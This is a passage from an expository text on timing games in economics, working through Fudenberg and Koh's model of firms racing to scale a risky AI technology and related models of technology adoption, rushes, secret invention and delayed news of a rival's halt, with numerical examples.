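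The width of the range between the bounds does not measure how much the firms harm each other. If profit is exp(0.8x − 0.5y), a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit but does not change the proportional gain from the firm's own progress. With the same hazard, the floor and the ceiling are both 3.47, so every equilibrium ends there, although the firms would again prefer to halt together at 1.01.

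A tax that takes the same proportion of profit at every level affects neither bound, because it leaves proportional growth unchanged. The discount rate does not affect them either, for the same reason as with a single developer facing a temporary danger, so making the firms more patient would not lower the ceiling.

A higher starting hazard can make disaster less likely overall. If the hazard in the example starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the floor falls to 0.94, the ceiling falls to 1.73, and the chance of disaster by the ceiling falls from 78% to 63%. In both cases, firms that stop at the ceiling do so when the hazard reaches 0.8. A hazard that starts higher reaches that level sooner, so less risk has accumulated by then.

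Fudenberg and Koh's online appendix applies the model to Cournot competition. Suppose that the price is 5 minus total output, that a firm at level x has a unit cost of exp(−x), and that the hazard is constant at 0.5. If a firm's unit cost is c and its rival's is d, its profit grows at the rate

4c/(5 − 2c + d).

At the ceiling, both firms have the same cost, and the condition 4c/(5 − c) = 0.5 gives c = 0.556 and a level of 0.588. At the floor, the rival's cost is still 1, and the condition 4c/(6 − 2c) = 0.5 gives c = 0.6 and a level of 0.511. The bounds are about four weeks apart, and the chance of disaster is between 23% and 25%.

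This range is much narrower than in the score contest, but the outcome is still bad for the firms. If both cut their costs together, competition passes much of the saving on to customers, and each firm's profit grows at only 2c/(5 − c). That rate equals the hazard at the start and is below it afterwards, so the firms would do best not to begin.

A larger market makes firms halt sooner in this case. If the price is 7 minus total output, the floor falls to 0.223 and the ceiling to 0.251. Firms in a large market already earn a good margin on each unit, so a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage.

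### More firms and other kinds of risk

The ceiling argument extends to any finite number of firms. With three firms at the ceiling, a firm that halts leaves the other two in the two-firm situation, and both halt at once. The same reasoning covers four firms, and so on. Fudenberg and Koh sketch this in a footnote, and the proofs in their appendix allow for any finite number.

The ceiling may rise with the number of firms. When n firms are level in the score contest, each has a share of 1/n and could still win the rest, so profit growth is 0.3 + 1 − 1/n. The ceiling is 3.94 with three firms and 4.48 with ten, and it never exceeds 4.68. Firms in a larger group also need more confidence in one another. The first of ten firms to halt must expect the other nine to respond, and each of those nine relies on the remaining firms in turn.

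The baseline model may understate the danger of having several firms at the frontier. If each runs its own risky experiments, the hazard may rise with the number of active firms. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in an extension with additive risk and prove that the frontier still cannot pass the level at which m(t, t) falls to the hazard created by one active firm.

The additional risk does not lower this limit, because the proof starts with the last active firm, which faces only the risk it creates. Suppose each active firm in the example adds a hazard of 0.2·exp(0.4t). The limit stays at 3.47, but if two firms both continue to that point, they accumulate twice as much hazard as before, and their chance of disaster rises from 78% to 95%.

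In another extension, the hazard stays at its highest level after everyone has halted. The firms then compare profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), as a single developer does when the danger is persistent. This can remove the ceiling. In the score contest, λ′/(r + λ) never reaches 0.4, while profit growth between level firms is 0.8, so the theorem puts no limit on the race. If the share sensitivity is only 0.1, the ceiling is 3.13, compared with 1.40 when the danger is temporary. There is no ceiling at sensitivities of 0.2 or more.

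Persistence can also reverse the effect of a higher hazard. With the share sensitivity still at 0.1, adding 0.05 to the hazard at every level raises the ceiling from 3.13 to 4.15, because firms with a shorter expected future have less to lose from another increase in risk.

In the extensions to additive and persistent risk, Fudenberg and Koh prove only upper limits on how far a race goes, so they do not establish how far it must go.

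### Unknown hazards, unequal firms and newcomers

In the baseline model, nobody knows which level is fatal, but both firms know the hazard at every level. If they disagree about the hazard, neither firm can be sure that the other will halt when it does. Suppose firm A believes the hazard in the score contest is 0.2·exp(0.4t), while firm B believes it is half that. If A halts at 3.47, B will want to continue alone to about 4.40. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyze such disagreements.

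They do not let firms learn about the hazard either. Suppose the hazard is constant and firms think it equally likely to be 10% or 50% a year, so their average estimate starts at 30%. After five years without a disaster, the lower figure looks much more likely, and the estimate falls to about 15%. This falling estimate breaks the assumption that the hazard never declines, and firms that were ready to halt might then continue.

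The firms are also identical. If their profit functions differed, each would have its own ceiling. The proof appears to work with the higher ceiling as the limit, as long as neither firm's profit growth later rises above the hazard again, but Fudenberg and Koh do not prove this. A head start is harder to handle. In the score contest, profit growth is 1.03 for a firm one level behind and 0.8 for a firm that is level, so the firm behind may want to continue after the leader has halted.

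Both bounds assume that a rival's progress never lowers m(x, y). This assumption could fail in a market where a growing lead makes each further step proportionally more profitable, for example because users switch to the leading system. A firm whose rival had halted far behind might then continue beyond the ceiling.

No firm can enter the race after it has begun. This matters because, in the ceiling argument, a firm that halts earns a safe income forever. If a newcomer could start developing after both firms had halted, it might advance the frontier again and bring back the danger. Choi and colleagues make entry a choice, but firms in their model choose when to release an AI system, not whether to join a race that others have left. In that model, a rush to release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more correlated.

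Finally, the proof depends on halts being permanent. If B could halt when A does and resume a month later, A's halt would no longer secure a safe income. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting out of this model and study it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing forever can be an equilibrium even though each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

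## The gap between the first and the last stop

The floor and the ceiling of the scaling race limit how far the last firm goes, but they don't determine how much earlier the other firm halts or whether any equilibrium comes close to either limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that either both firms halt at the ceiling or they halt at different dates, both before it.

Two firms that are level below the ceiling cannot halt together, because each would rather continue alone after the other halts. The same reasoning rules out a joint halt below the floor.

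One firm also cannot halt early while the other continues to the ceiling, because the early firm would do better by planning to continue to the ceiling too. If both halted there, the danger would last no longer than if the firm had halted early, but the firm would own a better technology. If the rival halted first, the firm would do better still. Halting early is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the rival halt before the ceiling.

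### When both firms halt at the ceiling

Both firms can halt at the ceiling in equilibrium if and only if L, the payoff from halting first, is at least as high at the ceiling as at every earlier date. If L is strictly higher at the ceiling than at every earlier date, every subgame-perfect equilibrium ends there.

In the score contest with a share sensitivity γ of 1, the payoffs are:

| First firm halts at | Second firm halts at | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
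|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.04 | 8.46 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.87 | 7.07 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 3.38 | 4.19 |
| 3.47 (the ceiling) | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The first firm's payoff keeps rising up to the ceiling, so both firms stop at 3.47 in every equilibrium. The floor of 1.91 is still a valid limit, but no equilibrium is close to it.

The condition is necessary because if halting first at some earlier date gave a firm a higher payoff, it would halt then. The strict condition also rules out every other equilibrium, but the reason is less obvious, because a firm might halt early out of fear of what its rival would do later.

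Suppose firm A halts first at some date before the ceiling. A would get more by waiting until the ceiling if firm B waited too. A is deterred from waiting only because B might halt first at a later date, when even the second firm to halt would get no more than A can get now. But B would get even less than A by halting first at that later date. B could also wait, so it would halt then only because A might halt first at a still later and worse date.

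Each threat thus depends on a later one, and the payoff from halting first falls at every step. The dates in the chain get later but stay below the ceiling, so they must converge to a limit. That limit cannot be before the ceiling, because being second is better by a definite margin there, and the chain would require that margin to shrink to zero. Nor can it be the ceiling, because L would then be falling toward its value there, so it would be higher at some earlier date than at the ceiling, which the condition excludes. In the table, the chain fails at its first step because the second firm always gets at least 3.64, while a firm that halts first before the ceiling always gets less than that.

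Fudenberg and Koh also give a simpler test for bunching. It divides the second firm's advantage over the first at each date by the time left before the ceiling. Bunching follows if the result always exceeds the fastest rate at which the second firm's payoff falls. The example passes narrowly, since the advantage is at least 1.6 for each remaining year and the second firm's payoff falls by at most about 1.5 a year.

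### A designated first firm

A pure-strategy equilibrium exists whether or not the condition holds. Fudenberg and Koh construct one by designating a firm to halt first. That firm picks the date that maximizes L, and its rival waits, then continues to its own best date. If the designated firm misses its date, it is still the one to halt first, and it picks the best date still available. The designated firm cannot gain by changing its date, and its rival already has the better role. The model does not determine which firm halts first, so there is a second equilibrium with the roles reversed.

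With the other parameters of the score contest unchanged, this construction gives:

| Share sensitivity γ | Floor | First halt | Second halt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 1.8 | 1.65 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 5.49 |

Fudenberg and Koh compute the equilibrium at selected values and report that it changes from bunched to spread at a sensitivity of about 1.8. Their condition, applied directly, first fails at about 1.54, and the gap between the first and last stop then grows from zero to about two months at 1.8.

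The change comes from how the second firm responds. Near the ceiling, a firm that delays stopping raises its profit at a proportional rate equal to the hazard. But the delay also makes its rival stop later, which prolongs the danger and reduces the firm's market share.

- At a sensitivity of 1, the hazard at the ceiling is 0.8, so delay raises profit at a rate of 0.8. A year's delay would move the rival's halt by 0.44 years. Each year of the rival's progress costs the first firm 0.8 in danger and 0.5 in lost share, so the cost of delay is 1.3 × 0.44, or 0.57. The firm waits.
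- At a sensitivity of 1.8, the gain is 1.2. The rival now moves by 0.63 years for each year of delay, at a cost of 2.1 × 0.63, or 1.32. The firm halts before the ceiling.

The first firm to halt gives up some technology to get its rival to halt sooner. At a sensitivity of 3, the first firm expects a payoff of 2.12 and its rival expects 3.40, while each would get only 1.90 if they halted together at the ceiling. The two halts are still only about four months apart, and the probability of disaster before the second halt is 89%, compared with 98% by the ceiling.

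### The range from floor to ceiling

The floor and the ceiling are equal when the rival's progress doesn't change a firm's own proportional return to scaling. More exactly, if the ceiling is positive and finite, the two are equal if and only if a firm at the ceiling has the same profit growth whether its rival is level with it or still at the start.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a profit function that has a separate term for the interaction between the two technologies. Let ψ(t) = 1 − exp(−t), which rises from 0 toward 1 as a technology advances. The logarithm of a firm's profit is

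gψ(x) − ψ(y) + kψ(x)ψ(y),

where x is its own level and y is its rival's. The number g measures the value of the firm's own progress, and k measures how much the rival's progress adds to that value. Profit growth is then

m(x, y) = exp(−x)·(g + k(1 − exp(−y))).

If k is zero, the rival's level drops out and the range closes. With g at 2, k at 0.5 and a hazard that is the same at every level, the bounds are:

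| Hazard rate | Floor | Ceiling | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.30 | 5.52 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the hazard approaches zero, the gap between the first and last stops approaches ln(1 + k/g), or about 0.22. When the hazard is low, the firms go far before stopping, so facing a rival that keeps pace is very different from facing one that never started. When the hazard is high, the firms stop so early that the rival has little time to affect anyone's incentives.

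The range of actual outcomes can be no wider than the gap between the bounds, but it may be narrower. In this example, a year's delay by the first firm changes when its rival stops by at most three months, so waiting is always the better choice and every equilibrium ends at the upper bound. The actual range is therefore zero at every hazard rate in the table.

The bounds are also too wide in the score contest with a sensitivity of 3. A firm that planned to halt first before 3.90 could instead wait until 3.90. It would get at least 3.40 if its rival halted before then and at least 2.12 if not. Both are more than it would get by halting earlier. So no first halt comes before 3.90, and the frontier reaches at least 4.24 in every equilibrium, far above the floor of 1.38. It also stays below the ceiling of 5.49, because the condition for bunching fails.

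### Clusters among several adopters

In the two-firm adoption example, preemption put ten years between the first adoption and the second. With three or more firms, it can instead bring adoptions closer together. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, study a version in which a firm earns nothing until it adopts and less with each further adopter. Two or more firms may adopt at the same moment in this version, even though it rules out both accidental ties and the late joint adoption that is possible in Reinganum's setting.

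In one of their examples, adoption at date t costs 20,000·exp(−0.24t) and the discount rate r is 10%. A sole adopter earns 440 a year, and three adopters earn 150 each. The outcome depends on what each firm earns when there are two:

| Profit with two adopters | First adoption | Second adoption | Third adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10.53 | 12.41 | 15.89 |
| 280.2 | 11.41 | 11.41 | 15.89 |
| 300 | 10.98 | 10.98 | 15.89 |

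The last firm has nobody left to preempt, so it adopts at its own best date, 15.89. The other dates follow by working backward. If two adopters earn 300 each, being second is much better than being third, so firms race for second place until its advantage is gone, at 10.98. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to adopt before then, but even a permanent monopolist would wait until 11.41 for the cost to fall, so no firm wants to go first. Once one firm adopts at 10.98, another follows immediately.

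If two adopters earn only 240 each, the race for second place is weaker and ends at 12.41. Adopting before then is now attractive, so there is a separate race for first place, which ends at 10.53.

The same rule works for any number of firms. It compares the date of the next adoption with the date a firm would prefer if it could keep the current position's profit forever. If the next adoption comes no later than the firm's preferred date, the two adoptions happen together. Otherwise, the earlier adoption moves to an even earlier date, until both positions are worth the same. All firms end up with the same payoff.

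Firms adopt in clusters when successive positions earn similar profits. In an example with five firms, the positions earn 340, 320, 300, 280 and 270, and all five firms adopt at different dates. If the third position earns 308 instead, the second and third firms adopt together, and if it earns 316, the first three adopt together. The last adoption is always separate as long as every firm can adopt profitably. If only some firms can, the race for the last profitable position can produce a cluster at the end too.

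Adding a rival can therefore delay the first adoption. With only two firms earning 440 and 240, the first adopts at 9.57 and the second at 13.93. A third firm brings the second adoption forward to 12.41. This shortens the leader's monopoly, so the leader waits until 10.53 to adopt. For entry into a Cournot market, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, prove that adding competitors beyond two never brings forward the first entry. They also find that every entry after the first comes earlier than is best for society. Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2023), in *Sunk costs, entry and clustering*, extend the analysis to three firms with different entry costs.

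Clusters are therefore ambiguous evidence. Studies of machine tools, cash machines and supermarket scanners found that firms adopted sooner after a rival had done so, which has been taken as evidence that firms learned or otherwise benefited from each other's adoption. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that preemption alone could produce the same pattern. An observer who knew the costs and saw two firms adopt at 10.98 and a third at 15.89 could still infer that a sole adopter would have earned at most about 488 a year, since at a higher profit one firm would have adopted before the other two.

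### Rushes in large groups

With a very large number of players, the gap between the first and last stop is a poor guide to when most of them stop, because most may stop at one moment and the rest over a long period. In *Rushes in Large Timing Games*, Anderson, Smith and Park (2017) study games in which the payoff depends on both the date and the player's place in the order. The payoff from stopping first grows until what they call the harvest time, then declines. Their central result is that when players would rather be neither first nor last, every equilibrium includes a rush, in which a group of them stops at the same instant.

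Players stop gradually only if each is indifferent between stopping now and stopping a little later. This requires later places to be worth less before the harvest time, when waiting is good in itself, and more after it, when waiting is bad in itself. If the middle places are best, the value of a place first rises and then falls, so neither kind of gradual stopping can fill every place in the order. The remaining players have to stop together, and each receives the average value of their places.

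Whether the rush comes early or late depends on the two ends of the order. Players are fearful if the first place is worth more than the average place, and greedy if the last one is. An earlier version of the theory, by Park and Smith (2009), in *Greed, Fear, and Rushes*, uses a simple example in which the value of a place is a parabola with an average of 1. For three positions of its peak, the rules give these results:

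| Best place in the order | Value of first and last place | Who rushes | Value of stopping at that date, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 1.08 and 0.58 (fear) | The first 37.5% | 52%, before the harvest time |
| Halfway through | 0.83 and 0.83 (neither) | The first 75% or the last 75% | 82%, before or after it |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.58 and 1.08 (greed) | The last 37.5% | 52%, after the harvest time |

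When players are fearful, some stop in an initial rush, and the others then stop one after another, at a falling rate, until the harvest time. When players are greedy, nobody stops before the harvest time. They then stop at a rising rate until those who remain stop in a rush.

In both cases, each player gets only 58% of what it would get if everyone stopped at the harvest time. The players cannot agree to do that because one of them could get 1.08 instead of 1 by stopping just before the others, if they are fearful, or just after, if they are greedy. If players are neither fearful nor greedy, everyone stopping at the harvest time is an equilibrium, but Anderson and colleagues set it aside because a player whose clock was slightly fast or slow would lose a lot.

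The theory covers both adopting and quitting. Park and Smith's example of an early rush is the hiring of American federal law clerks long before they finish their studies, and their example of a late rush is the selling that ends a financial bubble. In Anderson and colleagues' model of a bubble, sellers are greedy if the market is liquid enough to absorb many sales, and fearful if a few sales could burst the bubble. Park and Smith (2008) find that with a finite number of players, periods of slow stopping can alternate with several rushes.

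### A later adopter with a better product

In the models so far, a firm that adopts later pays less but does not get better technology. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1995) let the technology keep improving while a firm waits. In some equilibria of their two-firm model, one firm launches a basic product early, while its rival keeps improving the technology and launches a better product later. In these equilibria, the later firm earns more, and competition to be first does not reduce the early firm's monopoly profit.

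In the original adoption example, the leader's best date was 9.24, but it adopted at 5.20 because leading at the best date was worth 3.88 and following only 2.78. If a better product raised the follower's payoff above 3.88 and left the leader's unchanged, neither firm would want to preempt a rival that planned to lead at 9.24. The first adoption would no longer come too early, although the two firms would still adopt at different dates.

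In this respect, the later adopter is like the second firm to stop in the scaling race, except that its extra development does not put its rival at risk of disaster.

### What widens or closes the gap

How far apart players stop depends largely on how one player's stop affects the others' incentive to wait. When one firm adopts a technology, adopting usually becomes less valuable for the remaining firms, so the adoption dates spread out. In the scaling race, a halt by one firm makes further progress less valuable for the remaining firm, or at least no more valuable, which brings the stopping dates closer together.

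| Type of game | What separates the dates | What brings them together |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms adopting | A large drop in profit from the first adopter to the second, and preemption | Heavy losses for a firm left behind, which can make late joint adoption an equilibrium |
| Several firms adopting | Large differences in profit between successive positions | Similar profits, with a strong race for the later positions |
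| Adoption with improving quality | Faster improvement in the product while a firm waits | Little improvement, so that waiting saves only money |
| Large groups | Strong fear or greed, which makes the rush smaller | A best place near the middle of the order, which makes the rush larger |
| The scaling race | Market shares so sensitive to a lead that an earlier halt makes the rival halt much sooner | A rival that would continue almost as far whenever the first firm halted |

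## Hidden progress, late news and doubt about the rival

In the games so far, each player has usually seen its rival's moves immediately. In practice, a laboratory may keep its results secret for years, and a company may learn only months later that a competitor has given up a project. Secrecy makes players less hasty in a race to be first. When the race is toward danger, a delay in learning that a rival has stopped can keep both firms going when each would rather stop.

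### Improving an invention in secret

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study two firms that can each patent an invention now or keep improving it in secret. Improvements arrive at random, and each adds a random amount to the invention's value. The first firm to patent ends the race and leaves the other with less, or with nothing. Neither firm knows how good its rival's invention is, only that the rival has not yet patented it.

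In the equilibria studied, a firm patents once its invention's value passes a threshold, and the threshold falls over time. A rival still in the race after six months has probably achieved little, but after ten years it may be one step away from patenting, so a firm that has waited that long settles for a less valuable invention.

The falling threshold also simplifies each firm's beliefs about its rival. An invention never loses value in this model, so a rival below today's threshold must have been below every earlier, higher one. A firm can therefore work out its rival's likely progress from today's date and threshold alone.

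For example, suppose that each firm's improvements arrive at a rate λ of 1 a year, and that each adds an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 1. Research costs nothing, the discount rate r is 0.1, and the firm that comes second gets nothing.

- A firm with no rival patents when its invention is worth 10. Beyond that point, a year's interest on the invention's value exceeds the 1 it can expect to add by waiting.
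- With a rival, the threshold starts at almost 10, because a rival that has only just begun would need one enormous improvement to patent first.
- The threshold then falls toward 0.91. Late in the race, almost any improvement by the rival would end it. A firm whose invention is worth z then risks losing z at a rate of 1 a year, on top of interest of 0.1z, so it patents when 1.1z = 1.

If the firms could see each other's progress, this fear would set in immediately, and they would undercut each other as in the adoption example. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that in every equilibrium the race would then end by the time the average value of the two inventions passed 0.91. Under secrecy, the threshold approaches that level only in the long run. They conclude that secrecy lengthens the race and delays the disclosure of inventions.

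The firms may benefit from the delay. If a firm's payoff from coming second does not depend on how good the winning invention is, two firms that pooled their information and shared the proceeds would wait longer than competing firms do. Secrecy then brings the competitors' timing closer to what is best for them jointly, though everyone else gets the invention later.

Stronger patents can delay disclosure. They let inventors keep a larger share of an invention's value, which makes patenting now worth more but also raises the value of any improvement they might make by waiting. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect can outweigh the first when research is expensive compared with developing the invention.

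### Letting an idea mature

Charles Darwin spent years assembling evidence for natural selection. In 1858, he received a paper from Alfred Russel Wallace that contained much the same theory, and he decided to publish a short sketch of his own. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) uses this episode to introduce a model of two scientists who compete for priority.

Each of two scientists has a breakthrough at a random date and keeps it secret. The idea is worthless at first and gains value as the scientist develops it, until it reaches the best age for publication. Whoever publishes first gets the value of the idea at that point, and the other gets nothing. A scientist with a breakthrough doesn't know whether the other has had one too.

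Suppose breakthroughs come at a constant rate λ. If the other scientist always waits the same length of time after a breakthrough before publishing, he also publishes at rate λ once that time has passed. A scientist should then publish when the proportional growth rate of her own idea's value is no longer above λ, because further delay would risk more than it gained.

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' example, an idea published m years after the breakthrough is worth

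exp(−0.1m)·(exp(0.05m) − 1).

The first factor is discounting at 10% a year, and the second is the growth of the idea minus a fixed cost of 1 for writing it up. A scientist with no rival would publish after 13.86 years. If each scientist has a breakthrough after one year on average (λ = 1), both publish after 0.93 years, and each can expect 9.1% of what a scientist without a rival would get.

Secrecy still protects them from a worse outcome. If both knew they had made the same breakthrough on the same day, each would try to publish first, and neither would let the idea mature at all. Preemption would again eliminate the whole advantage of being first.

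If breakthroughs become more frequent as a research field develops, competition increases, and scientists who have their breakthroughs later let their ideas mature for less time. In the example, the waiting time is 3.65 years at a constant rate of 0.2 breakthroughs a year and 0.48 years at a constant rate of 2. If the rate rises gradually toward 2, the waiting time falls toward 0.48 years, so the most complete work appears early in the field's life. If the field goes out of fashion and breakthroughs become rarer, the most complete work appears late.

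Better scientists can therefore publish less developed work. If both become quicker at making discoveries, each faces a greater risk of being preempted and publishes sooner. They wait longer if they instead become quicker at developing an idea once they have it, because each extra month improves the work more.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider a "hare" that makes breakthroughs more often than a "tortoise". The hare always lets its ideas mature longer, because it faces the slower rival. If the gap between their breakthrough rates widens, the tortoise publishes even less mature work.

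### When news of a halt arrives late

In both models, the race ends when either player acts, and the other learns of it immediately, but the scaling race ends only when both firms have halted. The argument for its ceiling relied on the assumption that a firm could halt there and count on its rival to see this and follow.

Fudenberg and Koh also analyze the case where the rival learns of a halt only after a random delay. News arrives at a constant detection rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The rival then learns that the firm has halted, but not when. Until news arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has halted.

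Halting first now has two disadvantages. While the rival remains unaware, it keeps advancing its technology and takes profit from the firm that has halted. The danger to both firms also continues.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example of this problem, a firm at level x with a rival at level y earns exp(αx − βy) a year. Its profit grows at rate α as it progresses and shrinks at rate β as its rival does. The hazard rate λ is constant and greater than α, so a firm that knew its rival had stopped would stop too. The ceiling is therefore zero, and if news were immediate, neither firm would start.

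Let r be 0.1, λ be 1, α be 0.5 and β be 0.25. (Fudenberg and Koh also assume that r exceeds α − β. Their own numbers violate this, but the payoffs below are finite without it.) The environment is stationary, which means that the firms face the same choice at every date, apart from the scale of their profits. For each dollar of current annual profit, a firm can expect the following:

- If both firms halt now, 1/r = 10.
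- If both race until disaster strikes, 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18.
- If one halts now and its rival halts on hearing of it, the first firm gets (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω).

If the news never arrived, halting first would be worth only 0.74, less than racing. Halting first and racing forever are equally good when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here. This critical detection rate corresponds to an average delay of 15 years.

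| Average delay of the news | Value of halting first | Chance that disaster strikes before the rival hears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 95% |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 94% |
| 5 years | 1.94 | 83% |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 50% |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 8% |

At or below the critical rate, endless racing is an equilibrium. A firm would halt if it knew its rival had halted, but it would probably find out too late. Each firm therefore expects that if it halted, its rival would keep racing until the news arrived. If news were immediate, the threat to keep racing would be empty, because the rival would learn of the halt in time and stop too.

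The critical delay is as long as 15 years because racing is worth very little when disaster strikes after one year on average. A safe income is worth more than eight times as much, so a 6% chance that the rival hears in time is enough to make halting worthwhile.

The critical rate falls if the technology is more dangerous, and it rises if scaling is more profitable or the firms are less patient. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, news would have to arrive within seven years on average to make halting first worthwhile.

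Even when news is slow, both firms can reach a good equilibrium by halting at the start, provided neither doubts that the other will halt. This holds at any detection rate, because a firm that continued alone would face a hazard of 1 a year for profit growth of only 0.5. Below the critical detection rate, the race may therefore end immediately or never, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

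Above the critical rate, every equilibrium in this stationary example ends with both firms halting, unless a disaster comes first. To see why, suppose a firm might race forever. After a long enough silence, its rival is unlikely to be planning to halt later. Either the rival has already halted, or it will continue until it hears that the firm has halted. In both cases, the firm does better to halt.

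### A war of attrition past the ceiling

Even when halting first is better than racing forever, each firm would prefer the other to go first. A firm that continues beside a halted rival until the news arrives gets

(1 + ω/r)/(r + λ − α + ω).

The payoff from halting second has the same numerator as the payoff from halting first but a smaller denominator. During the delay, the continuing firm's profit grows at the rate α, while the halted firm's profit shrinks at the rate β. With an average delay of one year, halting second is worth 6.88 and halting first is worth 4.68.

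Both roles also lose value as the firms continue to race, so this is a war of attrition. Unlike in an ordinary one, even the winner would prefer both firms to halt now, which would be worth 10.

Fast news keeps the contest short because it makes the advantage of going second small. When ω is large, that advantage is roughly (α + β)/(rω). With an average delay of one month, its exact value is 0.54. Each year of joint racing initially reduces the value of a joint halt by (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5, so about 26 days of joint racing reduce it by as much as a player gains from going second.

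Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. If news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of order 1/ω in every equilibrium, where ω is the detection rate. The overshoot includes the time both firms spend waiting for each other to halt and the delay before the second firm hears that the first has halted. As ω grows, the overshoot shrinks to zero, which restores the original ceiling.

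The proven limit is very conservative. In the example, it applies only if news takes less than about 20 days to arrive on average, although every equilibrium ends whenever the average delay is below 15 years. The theorem guarantees an expected overshoot of at most five months if the average delay is a week, and at most 15 days if it is a day.

The theorem also requires that the hazard and the damage done by a rival's progress stay below some limit, and that this damage never fades away. The score contest used earlier to illustrate the ceiling fails the first requirement because its hazard grows without limit, so the theorem does not show that fast news keeps the overshoot small in that contest.

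Slow information also makes cooperation harder when firms can pause and restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer lag before firms deploy what they have built makes it more tempting to break a joint slowdown.

### A rival that may never halt

So far, each firm has been sure that if it halted, its rival would halt on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type, which never halts, whatever it learns, rather than the ordinary "rational" type. A firm that did not believe in the danger might behave like the crazy type.

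In the ordinary war of attrition, a small chance of facing someone who never quits can make one side give way at once. In the scaling race, the same doubt makes halting less attractive. Giving way in an ordinary contest ends a side's losses from fighting, but a firm that halts while its rival never does still faces the danger and also loses market share. In the example, its payoff falls from 1.18 to 0.74.

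Two rational firms can avoid this outcome in two ways, which require different degrees of trust. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is. Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 0.09 mean about 8%.

**Halting together.** Both firms plan to halt on the same date without waiting for news. The temptation is to continue until the news arrives, to make sure that the rival really has halted. If the rival is rational, waiting costs the firm the difference between an immediate joint halt and going second. If the rival never halts, waiting saves the 0.44. The joint halt therefore holds if

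odds × (10 − value of going second) ≥ 0.44.

**Halting first and being followed.** One firm halts and hopes that its rival will respond to the news. If the rival is rational, the firm gains the difference between halting first and racing forever. If the rival never halts, the firm loses the 0.44. Halting first is worthwhile if

odds × (value of halting first − 1.18) ≥ 0.44.

With an average delay of four years, the joint halt requires odds of at least 0.074, or a probability of 7%. Halting first requires odds of 0.43, or 30%. These two numbers divide the possible levels of trust into three zones:

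| Odds that the rival is rational | Zone | Equilibrium outcomes for two rational firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.074 | Low trust | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| 0.074 to 0.43 | Medium trust | An immediate joint halt and an endless race are both equilibria |
| Above 0.43 | High trust | Endless racing is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and an immediate joint halt remains possible |

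The required odds are low because a joint halt gains 10, while halting beside a rival that never halts loses only 0.44. A smaller gain or a larger loss would raise the required odds.

In the high-trust zone, Fudenberg and Koh prove a limit on the probability that two rational firms never halt. It is at most

(odds needed to halt first / actual odds)².

At even odds, this is 19% if news takes four years on average and 0.3% if it takes one month.

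The square appears because the race goes on forever only if both firms hold out. Suppose that firm A, if rational, holds out with a probability greater than the ratio in the formula. Then, however long the silence lasts, firm B still thinks it likely enough that A is rational, still racing and ready to respond to a halt. B therefore does better to halt than to wait forever. So either one firm is certain to halt, or each holds out with a probability no greater than the ratio.

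This limit applies only when both firms are rational. If either firm is the type that never halts, the hazard never ends and disaster is certain. If each firm has an even chance of being rational, both are rational only a quarter of the time, so disaster is certain in the other three quarters of cases, however well the rational firms coordinate.

### Why faster news can hurt

Faster news makes halting first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. It also makes it cheaper to wait and check that the rival has halted, which can destroy a joint halt. The two requirements therefore move in opposite directions:

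| Average delay | Odds needed to halt together | Odds needed to halt first | What rational firms can do at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.074 | 0.43 | Halt together or race forever |
| 2 years | 0.096 | 0.21 | Only race forever |
| 1 year | 0.14 | 0.12 | Only race forever |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 0.086 | One can halt first and the other can follow |

At odds of 0.09, the joint halt fails once the detection rate exceeds about 0.43 a year, which is an average delay of 2.3 years. Halting first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79, an average delay of just under seven months. Between these rates, every equilibrium is an endless race, although two rational firms could have halted together if news had been slower. (Fudenberg and Koh give the odds as 0.09 in one place and 0.10 in another. Their formulas match 0.09, while odds of 0.10 would give rates of 0.55 and 1.45.)

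The joint halt does not return when news becomes even faster. Above a rate of 1.79, one firm has to halt without knowing what kind of rival it faces, while the other waits for the news. The model does not determine which firm halts first, and each would prefer to wait. The limit on endless racing is also weak at these odds, at 90% when news takes six months on average and still 30% when it is immediate.

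With these parameters, faster news causes this kind of harm only at odds between about 0.074 and 0.13, where each firm thinks its rival has a 7% to 12% chance of being rational. At higher odds, as news gets faster, halting first becomes worthwhile before the joint halt fails. At odds of 0.5, for instance, halting first is worthwhile at any news rate above 0.22, and the joint halt remains possible until the rate reaches 5.1. Faster news then rules out endless racing as a certain outcome well before it makes the joint halt impossible.

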